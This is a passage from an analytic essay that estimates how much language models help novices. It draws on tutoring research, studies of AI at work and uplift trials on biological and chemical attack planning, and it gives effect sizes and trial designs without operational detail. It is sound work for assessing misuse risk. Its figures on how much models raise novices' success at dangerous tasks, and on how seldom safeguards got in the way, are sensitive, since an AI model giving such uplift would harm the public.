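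The usual explanation is that pupils asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer and copied it. They finished more problems but did less of the thinking the problems were meant to produce. Pupils in Aleven's study of geometry software did something similar when they clicked through to the last hint. The explanation also fits VanLehn's finding that students seldom learn unless they first get stuck, because a chatbot that gives them the answer keeps them from getting stuck.

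Unrestricted chatbots can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. The students who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test without it, and they still had an advantage a week later. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid for good results. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it freely scored 0.21 SD higher than students who had to read the textbook first.

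These results fit together if the harm depends on whether the model takes over the exercise that would have taught the skill. In Turkey, students were meant to learn by solving problems, which the chatbot could do for them. In the American experiment, the model mostly took over the writing. An earlier draft by Contractor and Reyes attributes part of the gain to time students moved from writing to looking for information, which is what the test measured. Students in the Fischer trial were preparing for an exam that rewarded knowing the material, so they had little reason to ask for anything except explanations. This explanation is an inference from a few quite different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

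Students can also learn to prompt an AI assistant to tutor them. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a trial at a Chilean university in which some students received three emails before their final exam, with prompts that told the course's AI assistant to act as a tutor, guide them step by step and point out errors in their reasoning. These students scored 0.22 SD higher. A few sentences of instruction were enough to make the assistant act more like a tutor, and anyone who wants to learn can write them.

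### When the person does not need to learn

The Turkish experiment measured both learning gain, the improvement that remains when the model is taken away, and assisted performance, what a person achieves while using the model. Most discussions of AI tutoring conflate the two. With the ordinary chatbot, assisted performance rose by 48% but the learning gain was negative. A tutoring trial would therefore correctly show that the tool harmed learning, while an uplift trial that tested people during practice would correctly show a large uplift.

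Someone who uses a language model to produce a working spreadsheet, a translated letter or a legal summary can use the output without learning to do the task. Tutoring studies therefore understate how much the model helps with such tasks, and the novice's starting skill and learning rate hardly matter.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tests how often models can complete real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, with human judges comparing the results to a paid professional's work. In the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 did as well as the professional or better on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the test first appeared. Newer models have come out since, so the share is probably higher now. On most projects, though, a customer who could not do the work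 would still have ended up with something a client would reject.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion when it tested six models on its staff's real tasks. As Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two strongest models on its general index. These models can solve famous mathematical problems, so the failures do not come from a lack of raw ability, but a user who delegates everything still has to notice what went wrong.

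When every step of a task must succeed, the steps a model cannot help with matter a great deal. Suppose a task has ten steps and a novice working alone gets each right 60% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If a model raises the success rate on nine of the steps to 95% but cannot help with the tenth, the chance of finishing becomes 0.95⁹ × 0.6, or about 38%.

If the novice can do that tenth step only one time in ten, the chance of finishing with the model falls to about 6%, compared with 0.1% without it. It can never exceed 10%, however good the model becomes at the other nine steps. The risk ratio is about 63 in both cases, even though the novice with the model succeeds more than a third of the time in the first case. Real steps are not independent, and people can often try again, so the exact numbers mean little. But a person can still usually fail even when the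 risk ratio is very large, and the success rate depends mainly on the step the model doesn't help with.

The tutoring evidence becomes relevant again at that step, because the novice has to acquire the missing skill and the model can only teach it. A novice who delegated all the earlier steps may also be worse prepared than one who worked through them, as the Turkish pupils were for their exam. I expect this disadvantage to be largest when the difficult step comes late and depends on understanding the earlier ones, and small when the step is a self-contained skill that the novice can practise separately.

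### Who gains while the model is available

Studies of ordinary jobs directly measure how well people perform with AI assistance, since workers keep the tool. One of the first large ones, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI system suggested replies to customers, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. In the 2023 version of the paper, agents with the system resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely gained.

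The system had learned from past conversations, including what the company's best agents did differently, and it gave beginners some of the phrasing and diagnostic habits that others had built up over months. The same mechanism operated in the experiment by Cho and colleagues, where GPT-4o extracted the steps that expert mathematics tutors followed. Agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions, because they kept part of their advantage when the system was down. Copying had stopped the Turkish pupils from learning, but it did not stop the agents, who handled real customers all day and could see in every conversation whether a reply had worked.

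AI support for human tutors produced a similar pattern. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial by Wang and colleagues in which tutors received suggestions from a language model during lessons. The suggestions raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports a trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The average effect on sales and profits was about zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The last two figures come from splitting the sample by past performance, so they deserve caution.

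The difference between the two jobs suggests an explanation. A support agent could send a suggested reply unchanged, so a weak agent with a good suggestion produced good work. A shop owner who received ten ideas for raising sales had to pick one that suited the shop and carry it out with little money, so the benefit depended on the owner's judgement. Assistance should therefore help the least skilled most when the model's output is the finished product. When the output is advice that the user must select, adapt and act on, more skilled people may gain more, and bad choices can leave weaker ones worse off.

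Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Better advice might help struggling owners more, particularly if the model asked about their circumstances before recommending anything, but they would still have to carry out the advice.

### Skilled developers and researchers

Early studies of work seemed to show that AI helps beginners and does little for experts. The strongest evidence that it does little for experts came from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. METR (2026) did not find this slowdown when it repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers who had a median of ten years' experience. Those who had taken part in the original study were about 18% faster with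 AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero.

METR does not trust even those figures, and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, so the experiment lost many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. As participants get used to working with AI, uplift trials risk the same problem, since the people who rely on it most will be the least willing to join a control group.

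In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was put. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and its earlier experiment had shown that programmers judge their own speed badly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

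METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of people who will not work without AI by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Some used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and others its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot with a single task, and it measured only the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one. The gain over working without AI is presumably larger, since the older model was already useful for this kind of work.

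There is little public evidence about the most skilled users, partly because companies keep evidence private. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

Taken at face value, these figures make it unsafe to assume that experts gain nothing from AI. A capable programmer now finishes in an afternoon what used to take a day. In the ten-step example, by contrast, a novice finishes a task they otherwise couldn't have. One kind of gain can't be converted into the other, because a time saving can only be measured on a task the person could have completed anyway, and the novice may not have been able to. A fair comparison would give novices and experts the same task, with and without a current model, and record how many finish and how long they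 take. None of METR's studies did this, so it is still unclear whether AI has narrowed or widened the gap between novices and experts on difficult technical work.

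## A forecast of uplift from the tutoring figures

The tutoring record supports a rough forecast of uplift, but not a real prediction, because the results of the uplift trials were already available. The arithmetic below reconstructs what someone who knew the tutoring literature could have expected. Several steps need judgement, which tends to be biased towards a known answer, so the ranges are more reliable than the central figures.

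Others have compared chatbots with teachers in this setting. In online arguments about open models, biosecurity researchers described a capable chatbot as something like a tutor that can explain experimental design, and critics replied that practical barriers mattered more than explanations. Jonas Sandbrink predicted in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models could become very effective laboratory assistants. Hong and colleagues cite Kestin's physics trial at Harvard as a precedent for testing AI on people. None of them converted measured tutoring effects into an expected success rate.

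### From an effect size to a success rate

The conversion also needs the success rate of novices who have only the internet. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, gives 12% for one of the harder tasks in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A forecaster in early 2025 would have had to guess this figure. A METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial describes novice ability as a major point of disagreement until the trial measured it.

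A success rate of 12% means odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136. Under the formula given earlier, the pooled tutoring effect of 0.37 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.96. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.267, or a success rate of about 21%.

*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) breaks down the pooled figure by type of tutor. Certified teachers raised scores by 0.59 SD, while nonprofessional tutors raised them by 0.21 SD. The table applies the same calculation to these figures, to VanLehn's average for human tutors and to Bloom's claim.

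| Starting figure | Effect size (SD) | Success rate, from 12% | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professional tutors | 0.21 | 17% | 1.4 |
| Pooled tutoring trials | 0.37 | 21% | 1.8 |
| Certified teachers | 0.59 | 28% | 2.4 |
| Human tutors in VanLehn's review | 0.79 | 36% | 3.0 |
| Bloom | 2.00 | 84% | 7.0 |

Northcutt and colleagues found chatbots about as good as expert human tutors, so an optimistic forecast could reasonably start from the row for certified teachers. No forecast should start from the last row, which is Bloom's. A forecaster who took Bloom's result at face value would have expected a model to raise the share of novices who complete a task from just over one in ten to more than eight in ten.

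The shape of the ability curve makes little difference to the forecast. On a normal curve, the pooled figure still gives 21%, VanLehn's gives 35% and Bloom's gives 80%. The starting rate is a much larger source of error. The 12% rate comes from about nine people in a control group of 76, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%. Help worth 0.37 SD would raise those two rates to 11% and 34%, so the number of novices who would succeed would be very uncertain even if we knew the effect of tutoring exactly.

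### From a tutor to a chatbot

A chatbot in an uplift trial differs from a school tutor in four ways that should change the starting figure of 0.37 SD. The multipliers below are rough judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

The control group in an uplift trial can use the whole internet, which lowers the forecast. The 0.37 SD already includes part of this correction, since the controls in tutoring trials mostly had ordinary lessons. Northcutt's 0.38 SD needs a larger correction because that control group had no instruction. If it shrank in the same proportion as the college software gain did against conventional teaching, about 0.16 SD would remain.

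The web holds far more material than a lesson, and a novice can look something up when stuck, but no teacher points to the right page. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control group could read discussion forums but could not post, so they had to find questions others had already asked. A multiplier of 0.8 seems fair, though the evidence supports the direction of the adjustment much better than its size.

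Some of a chatbot's advantage over the web may be speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), novices can find relevant information and put it in context faster with general-purpose AI than with internet searches alone. In a trial with a deadline, working faster raises the success rate. It would do less to raise a person's chance of eventually succeeding if they had no deadline.

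Nobody supervises the learner, which also lowers the forecast. The evidence that pupils neglect optional help is strong, but it applies poorly to adults with their own goals. Northcutt and colleagues excluded sessions in which participants made little effort, so their result already describes people who took the exercise seriously. But their AI tutors received a list of each student's mistakes before the session, whereas a general chatbot starts out knowing nothing about the user.

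Willing users also leave some help unused. The novices in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, but METR points out that many of those with a model never showed it an image. A multiplier of 0.75 allows for missed help without assuming that the novice misses as much as a bored pupil would.

An uplift trial tests one narrow task, which raises the forecast. Education Next cites a finding by Matthew Kraft that educational programmes in general, not only tutoring, have effects about twice as large on narrow tests as on broad ones. This is the best-supported of the four adjustments, at least for written tests.

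A laboratory task is narrow in subject, but success can depend on a dozen small skills that the novice never thought to ask about, so the task is less like a quiz on last week's lesson than it first appears. The pooled 0.37 SD also already mixes narrow tests with broad ones. For both reasons, the adjustment should be less than the full doubling, and a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable compromise.

The model may also do part of the work itself, which can push the forecast up a long way. Tutoring figures cannot show how far, because a tutor who sat the exam for the pupil would be cheating. Suppose a novice hands in the model's answer on a share c of the questions, the model's answers are right at a rate m, and the novice's own answers are right at a rate n. Then:

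success rate = c × m + (1 − c) × n

If the model is right 60% of the time, and a novice uses its answer on 70% of the questions and gets 20% of the rest right after some tutoring, the novice scores 48%. That is four times the starting rate of 12%, a gain of about 1 SD, which is well above the middle of the tutoring range. A novice who copied every answer would score 60%, and some novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues could have done this. A novice's own judgement improves the score only if the novice tends to overrule the model when it is wrong.

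Better models raise m directly, but Northcutt's trial suggests that they do not teach much better. The forecast for written tasks will therefore go out of date faster than the forecast for manual ones. In physical work a novice can delegate the planning, such as choosing between two methods, but not the movements, so adjusting for delegation adds only a little, and the table leaves it out of the running total.

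| Adjustment | Direction | How well supported | Multiplier | Effect size so far | Success rate, from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tutoring effect | | Well | | 0.37 | 21% |
| Controls have the internet | Down | Direction fairly well, size poorly | 0.8 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Nobody supervises | Down | Well for pupils, poorly for motivated adults | 0.75 | 0.22 | 17% |
| One narrow task | Up | Well for paper tests, untested for manual work | 1.5 | 0.33 | 20% |
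| Model does part of the work | Up | Well for written work, little evidence for manual work | None | 0.33 for manual work, perhaps 1 for written work | 20% for manual work, perhaps 48% for written work |

The first three adjustments nearly cancel only because of the multipliers chosen. Someone more pessimistic about chatbots could use 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which leaves 0.09 SD and a success rate of 14%. Someone who expected motivated novices to ignore the web and use the model well could use 1, 1 and 2, which gives 0.74 SD and 34%. Effects vary even more across individual tutoring programmes. Kraft and colleagues' interval for one further programme, −0.31 to 1.16 SD, corresponds to success rates from 7% to 53%. The tutoring evidence is enough to reject the claim that a chatbot will make most novices succeed at a difficult manual task, but it rules out very little else.

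### Tasks made of several steps

Many tasks require a series of steps, and small gains at each step can multiply. Suppose a task has three independent steps and a model makes success at each step 1.25 times as likely. Success at the whole task then becomes 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95 times as likely. If the model doesn't help with one of the steps, success becomes 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56 times as likely.

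Help worth 0.37 SD makes a novice 1.25 times as likely to complete a step that they already complete about 59% of the time. If they already complete a step 90% of the time, help can make them at most 1.11 times as likely to complete it.

The hardest step still caps the success rate, as in the earlier ten-step example. If the three steps have success rates of 60%, 50% and 10%, 3% of novices finish alone. If a model makes success at each step 1.25 times as likely, 5.9% finish. That nearly doubles the success rate, but 94 in 100 novices still fail.

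Treating the steps as independent exaggerates the effect of multiplying their probabilities. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks in the laboratory trial as the product of the chances of completing each. That holds only if each chance is measured among people who have completed the tasks before it. The internet-only group's success rates on the three tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%, which multiply to 1.2%, yet about 7% of the group completed all three. The same capable and persistent people tend to succeed across tasks, and the trial opened some tasks only to people who had met earlier criteria.

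At the opposite extreme, everyone who manages the hardest step also manages the rest, so the success rate for the whole task equals the rate for the hardest step. If the model makes success at each of three steps 1.25 times likelier, success at the whole task also becomes only 1.25 times likelier. If the model does not help with the hardest step, the success rate for the whole task does not change. Real tasks fall between these extremes, so multiplying the gains across many steps gives an upper limit.

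Repeated attempts raise the success rate but tend to shrink the ratio between assisted and unassisted success. A novice with a 5% chance on each attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Help that raises the chance per attempt to 9% raises the overall chance to about 61%, so a ratio of 1.8 per attempt becomes 1.5 overall. A trial that allows unlimited attempts, as the laboratory trial did, should therefore show a smaller ratio than one that allows only one, even if the model helps equally on each attempt.

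*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in Georgetown University's international affairs journal, argues that threat assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of integrating one stage with the next. In the forecast, integration counts as an additional step with its own success rate. A trial that tests stages separately leaves it out, so multiplying the stages' success rates would make the whole task look easier than it is. Whether a model helps with integration is an open question. It might help quite well with planning, since one conversation can hold the whole plan, but less well when the output of one stage turns out slightly wrong for the next.

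### Three predictions and what would count against them

A forecast made after the fact can still be useful if it commits to numbers before the next trial. Gupta and colleagues conclude from their own study that thresholds should be set before a trial, and METR found that predictions registered in advance were a very useful reference point for the laboratory trial. The predictions below use effect sizes so that they do not depend on how hard a particular trial is.

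**On written tasks, novices should gain 0.5 SD or more.** The model can supply the finished product, so both tutoring and delegation contribute. An effect of 0.5 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, and 1 SD to about 6. A trial would count against this prediction if the model alone did well on the task but the whole confidence interval for the novices' gain lay below 0.3 SD, an odds ratio of about 1.7. Defenders of the prediction could explain away such a result by claiming that the control group found a complete answer on the web. Researchers should have someone search for one before the trial, because afterwards that claim could be used to excuse any failure.

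On hands-on tasks where the model cannot observe the work, the gain should be smaller, between about 0.1 and 0.5 SD. That would raise a 12% success rate to between 14% and 25%, with a central guess of 20%. The range is narrower than the extreme multipliers allowed, to make the prediction easier to refute.

Sandbrink's 2023 article reaches the same view in a different way. It predicts that assistants will do little to help with bodily know-how, such as the muscle memory for using an instrument, but will make undocumented details less of a barrier when people could put them into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise distinguishes uplift in practical skill from uplift in knowledge.

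A hands-on gain of 0.8 SD or more, which would raise success from 12% to at least 37%, would count against the prediction. So would a hands-on gain as large as the same people's gain on written tasks. A gain reliably below 0.1 SD would also count against it, because it would mean that explanation barely helps with hands-on work. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. From 12%, that would take a gain of 0.55 SD, slightly above the predicted range, so it would be a moderate surprise.

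A lack of statistical significance alone would show very little. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 330 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20%. With 76 per group, as in the laboratory trial, the chance is roughly one in four. Detecting a rise from 12% to 37% takes only about 45 per group, so trials with 76 per group can rule out very large effects on manual work but will usually miss the smaller effect that the tutoring record predicts.

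Scoring the parts of a task separately would test the prediction better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measures of information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, and warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies. If the tutoring account is right, the same group of people should gain most in information gathering and planning, and least in physical execution.

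**Novices should show larger risk ratios than experts but remain worse at catching the model's errors.** The first prediction is almost arithmetic, because the same gain in SDs multiplies a low success rate by more than a high one. Experts would have to gain much more in SDs to reverse that order. A trial would refute the prediction if experts started from a much higher success rate and still matched the novices' ratio. Comparing effect sizes is a more demanding test. Equal gains in SDs would fit the tutoring evidence, while gains several times larger for experts would suggest that using a model well depends mostly on expertise.

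The second half concerns how people use the model's answers. Researchers could test it by giving novices and experts the same answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many wrong ones each group rejects. The prediction would fail if novices rejected as many wrong answers as experts did, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

Brief training could make this forecast wrong. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that students' prior knowledge was linked to their exam scores after AI-assisted learning, but that the link weakened substantially once the analysis accounted for how proactively and critically students used the assistant. This is only a correlation, and critical use may simply reflect prior knowledge. But if critical use is a habit that people can learn in an afternoon, a short training session would close much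 of the gap between novices and experts, and forecasts based on untrained novices would be too low.

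## Uplift trials on written and computer tasks

The tutoring figures led to a forecast that novices would gain at least half a standard deviation on written tasks, where they can submit a model's output. Several trials have tested people on such tasks in the domains that worry governments. Only two compared more than fifty novices with and without a model, and their results differ considerably.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of biology tasks

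The larger gain appeared in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the trial with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The researchers chose eight sets of difficult biology tasks, six of questions and two of programming work. Control participants could search the web. The others could also use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were current in mid-2025, and could put the same question to several of them.

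Access to models raised accuracy roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's odds ratio of 4.16 converts to an effect of 0.79 SD (95% CI 0.53 to 1.06). Both percentages are estimates adjusted for variation in the data. The unadjusted averages on individual task sets, shown in the table, were mostly higher. A dash means there is no score for that group in the paper's text.

| Task set | Novices, web only | Novices with models | Experts, web only | Models alone |
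|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology questions | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Practical research questions | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (a hard general test) | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best model) |
| One of the programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
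| A long design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered all the question sets, switching between the two conditions from task to task, so each served as their own control. The other 47 participants could program, and typically did a single programming or design task in one condition.

The comparison with experts therefore rests on ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film. Unlike most of the sample, who had scientific training, they were complete beginners in biology, and they still gained a great deal. This weakens the earlier suggestion that people with no relevant training gain fewer percentage points than people with some, at least when the task is to answer a question. But these ten may not have been typical beginners, because some participants had experience testing language models and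 writing prompts, which most people without a science degree lack.

With models, these novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the virology questions, novices with only the web scored about 0.9 SD below the experts, and access to models raised novice scores by about 1.1 SD. But the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. An expert with a model and the same time limit as the novices would probably have done better than either group. The result shows that a model can make up for missing knowledge on these questions, but not that expertise no longer helps.

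Even fewer people, fifteen, attempted each programming task, so the averages of 16.7% and 77.8% could represent one person out of six and seven out of nine. On another programming task, everyone in both groups scored zero, so the result can't show whether the model helped.

### Models alone and the match with human tutors

The 0.79 SD figure equals VanLehn's average for human tutors to two decimal places, but there are good reasons to treat the match as a coincidence rather than as evidence that a chatbot helps about as much as a tutor.

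VanLehn's figure is a learning gain, while the figure from Zhang and colleagues compares assisted performance with that of people who had full web access. The interval around the Zhang figure is half a standard deviation wide, and VanLehn's figure depends noticeably on a single study. When percentages are converted to standard deviations, the result also depends on the assumed distribution of ability. If ability is normally distributed, a rise from 5% to 17% is a gain of 0.69 SD.

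The effect also varied widely between task sets. By the same conversion, access to models raised scores by about 1.1 SD on the virology questions and 1.0 SD on the pathogen questions, but slightly lowered them on the long design exercise. A different choice of tasks would have moved the average up or down by several tenths of an SD.

Copying could explain much of the gain. On the pathogen questions, an average model working alone scored 41.1% and novices with models scored 41.3%. Someone who copied every answer from an average model without learning any biology would have done about as well as those novices. About four in five participants with models asked the models directly for answers to key questions.

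On several other sets, the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers more often. Models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology questions, nearly twice the 25.3% that novices with models scored. If novices would have answered 10% of those questions correctly by themselves, then under the delegation formula given earlier, a score of 25.3% corresponds to using the model's answer on about 39% of the questions and their own on the rest.

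Many of the questions listed between four and ten statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected every true statement and no false one. A novice who changed one selection in a model's correct answer therefore scored zero. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gave partial credit, and novices with models led on that measure too, so the all-or-nothing rule did not create the gain. The rule may well explain part of the gap between novices with models and the models alone.

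The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on more open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 18 tasks, each with one participant. Some participants also found questions from the test published in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

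If copying drives the gain, the uplift should grow as models improve, even if novices learn nothing more. Models have improved a great deal since the trial. In tests by the AI company Reflection, 13 models with freely downloadable weights scored 48% to 61% on a 2026 release of the pathogen questions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), all above the 41% that novices reached with the leading models of mid-2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for a model with tools. A novice who only copied could now expect to beat the participants in the 2025 trial easily.

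### How the novices used the help

Participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes. On most task sets, scores rose over time in the group with models and barely changed in the control group. This may be because web searches on a difficult question soon stop returning anything a beginner can use, whereas a chatbot can explain the same point in another way.

The participants' views of the help did not match its measured effect. 35% of responses named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, 25% named finding information and only 12% named catching errors. The researchers also classified the participants' written answers and notes. The share of responses in which a major error had been corrected was 37 percentage points higher with models (interval 6 to 67). Models did not significantly change how often people explained or researched things independently. Correcting errors was also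 central to the human tutoring cycle, so this is the finding that most resembles tutoring, but software classified the responses and the interval leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

Novices with models were also more confident than controls. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for controls who said the same. The models improved their judgement a little, but a novice who felt certain was still more likely to be wrong than right. A confident wrong answer loses one mark on a test but could waste weeks in a project with many dependent steps.

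Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A beginner who checks a correct answer against a web page can misunderstand the page and reject the answer. Deferring would help less on tasks where models do badly.

The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure is based on what participants wrote, and some who met refusals might not have mentioned them. Still, refusals clearly did not prevent a large gain.

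Zhang and colleagues tracked language model use on their own platform but could not rule out that the control group used models elsewhere. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues isolated its control group more securely by blocking language models outright. Zhang and colleagues argue that the staff who answered the questions had little reason to cheat, since they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores.

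### The exercise on which models did not help

On the long design exercise, which allowed up to 13 hours, the control group averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. The researchers think this happened because they gave everyone the key published paper at the start. Participants then didn't have to find the right source, which a model might have made much easier, and the exercise tested how well they could read a paper.

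This explanation fits the tutoring research, in which the measured gain from help depended on what the control group already had. Likewise, giving both groups a good document should reduce the model's advantage. If the explanation is right, part of the uplift on other tasks comes from finding sources, so uplift should be smallest where a complete, readable guide is already easy to find.

But the trial provides little evidence for this or any other explanation. Only 15 people did the exercise, seven in one group and eight in the other. The confidence interval around any difference therefore extends about 1 SD on each side, so the true effect could have been as large as the average over all the sets. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions and had to exclude three of the ten marking criteria from the human scores on one part. This null result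 is too uncertain to count against the forecast for written tasks or to support the idea that models are useless for long projects.

### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights trial

The trial by Gupta and colleagues is much larger. Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a risk consultancy, recruited 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Each participant wrote a plan for a hypothetical attack, and nobody carried out any part of the plans. Participants in the biological, chemical and radiological domains had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree. The nuclear domain had no minimum and allowed at most two relevant courses. Most participants therefore had more relevant training than one of two comparison groups and less than the other, the groups being the ten people who answered the biology questions for Zhang and colleagues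 and the users that Anthropic's policy describes.

The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups of similar size, usually about 45 people:

- a crossover group, which planned with only the web on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second;
- a control group, which planned with only the web and did not return;
- a treatment group, which planned with a model from the start and did not return.

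The researchers measure two kinds of uplift. "Generative uplift" is the gain from having a model while writing a new plan, which they measure by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without a model on the first day. "Revisionist uplift" is the gain from using a model to improve an existing plan, which they measure by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

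Four to six specialists graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Before collecting the data, the researchers set three conditions for confirming uplift in a domain. Some measure of plan quality had to improve by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and both comparisons had to show it.

Only one of the four domains met the standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and a repeat of the tests no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

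The quality of the model's instructions did not predict uplift. In the domain with confirmed uplift, specialists rated the model's instructions at least as good as an expert's in 68% of plans. In another domain, the share was 69%, but the researchers did not confirm any uplift. Evaluators who tested only the model's answers, without a control group, would have judged the two domains equally worrying.

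The crossover group had both a model and a second day of work, but the control group did not come back to revise its plans without a model. Any improvement between the first-day and second-day plans could therefore come from the model, the extra time or seeing the first plan with fresh eyes. Bloom's experiments shared this weakness. It matters less than it might here because the researchers also required an improvement in the comparison between groups, which does not have this problem.

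The strict standard also makes moderate gains hard to confirm. For new plans, the trial compared about 45 people with a model to 90 without. If the correction for multiple tests covered 20 measures, a difference would have to reach about 0.55 SD to be statistically significant, and the trial would reliably detect only gains of about 0.7 SD or more. A gain of 0.5 SD, the bottom of the forecast range for written tasks, would usually not have reached significance. The results in the other three domains are therefore compatible with either moderate uplift or none.

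The two large trials probably also differ because Zhang and colleagues used questions with correct answers, which a model could supply. A plan has many parts that must fit together, and specialists judge it as a whole, so copying one good paragraph from a model improves it only slightly. This would make the answer to a single question a poor guide to the quality of longer work.

### Twenty beginners and no control group

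Reflection ran a much smaller study before releasing Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. An outside company recruited 20 people with no science or engineering background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another downloadable model, to write a plan for a difficult laboratory project in five hours. One specialist marked the plans against 14 requirements.

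Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi participant scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. These results do not reliably distinguish the two groups. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

The study cannot support that conclusion, because nobody worked with only the internet. If 20 people with only the internet had all scored zero, the three non-zero scores out of 20 would be weak evidence of some uplift. If some of them had done better, the models might have lowered scores. The study does show that complete beginners usually fail at this task with a strong model and five hours. In the study, 15% scored above zero, and with 20 people the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

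Pass-or-fail marking of each requirement probably contributed to the zeros, because a plan that partly met several requirements could score nothing. This floor effect could hide a real gain, and a future trial with the same participants would need an easier scale to detect partial answers.

### Novices against experts

The forecast was that novices would have larger risk ratios than experts but similar gains in SD. The trial that comes closest to testing this is OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in 2024. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

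Experts therefore gained two to three and a half times as much as students, contrary to what most people expected. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the difference between them is even less certain. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could have detected a difference only if experts had gained at least about 0.8 SD more than students.

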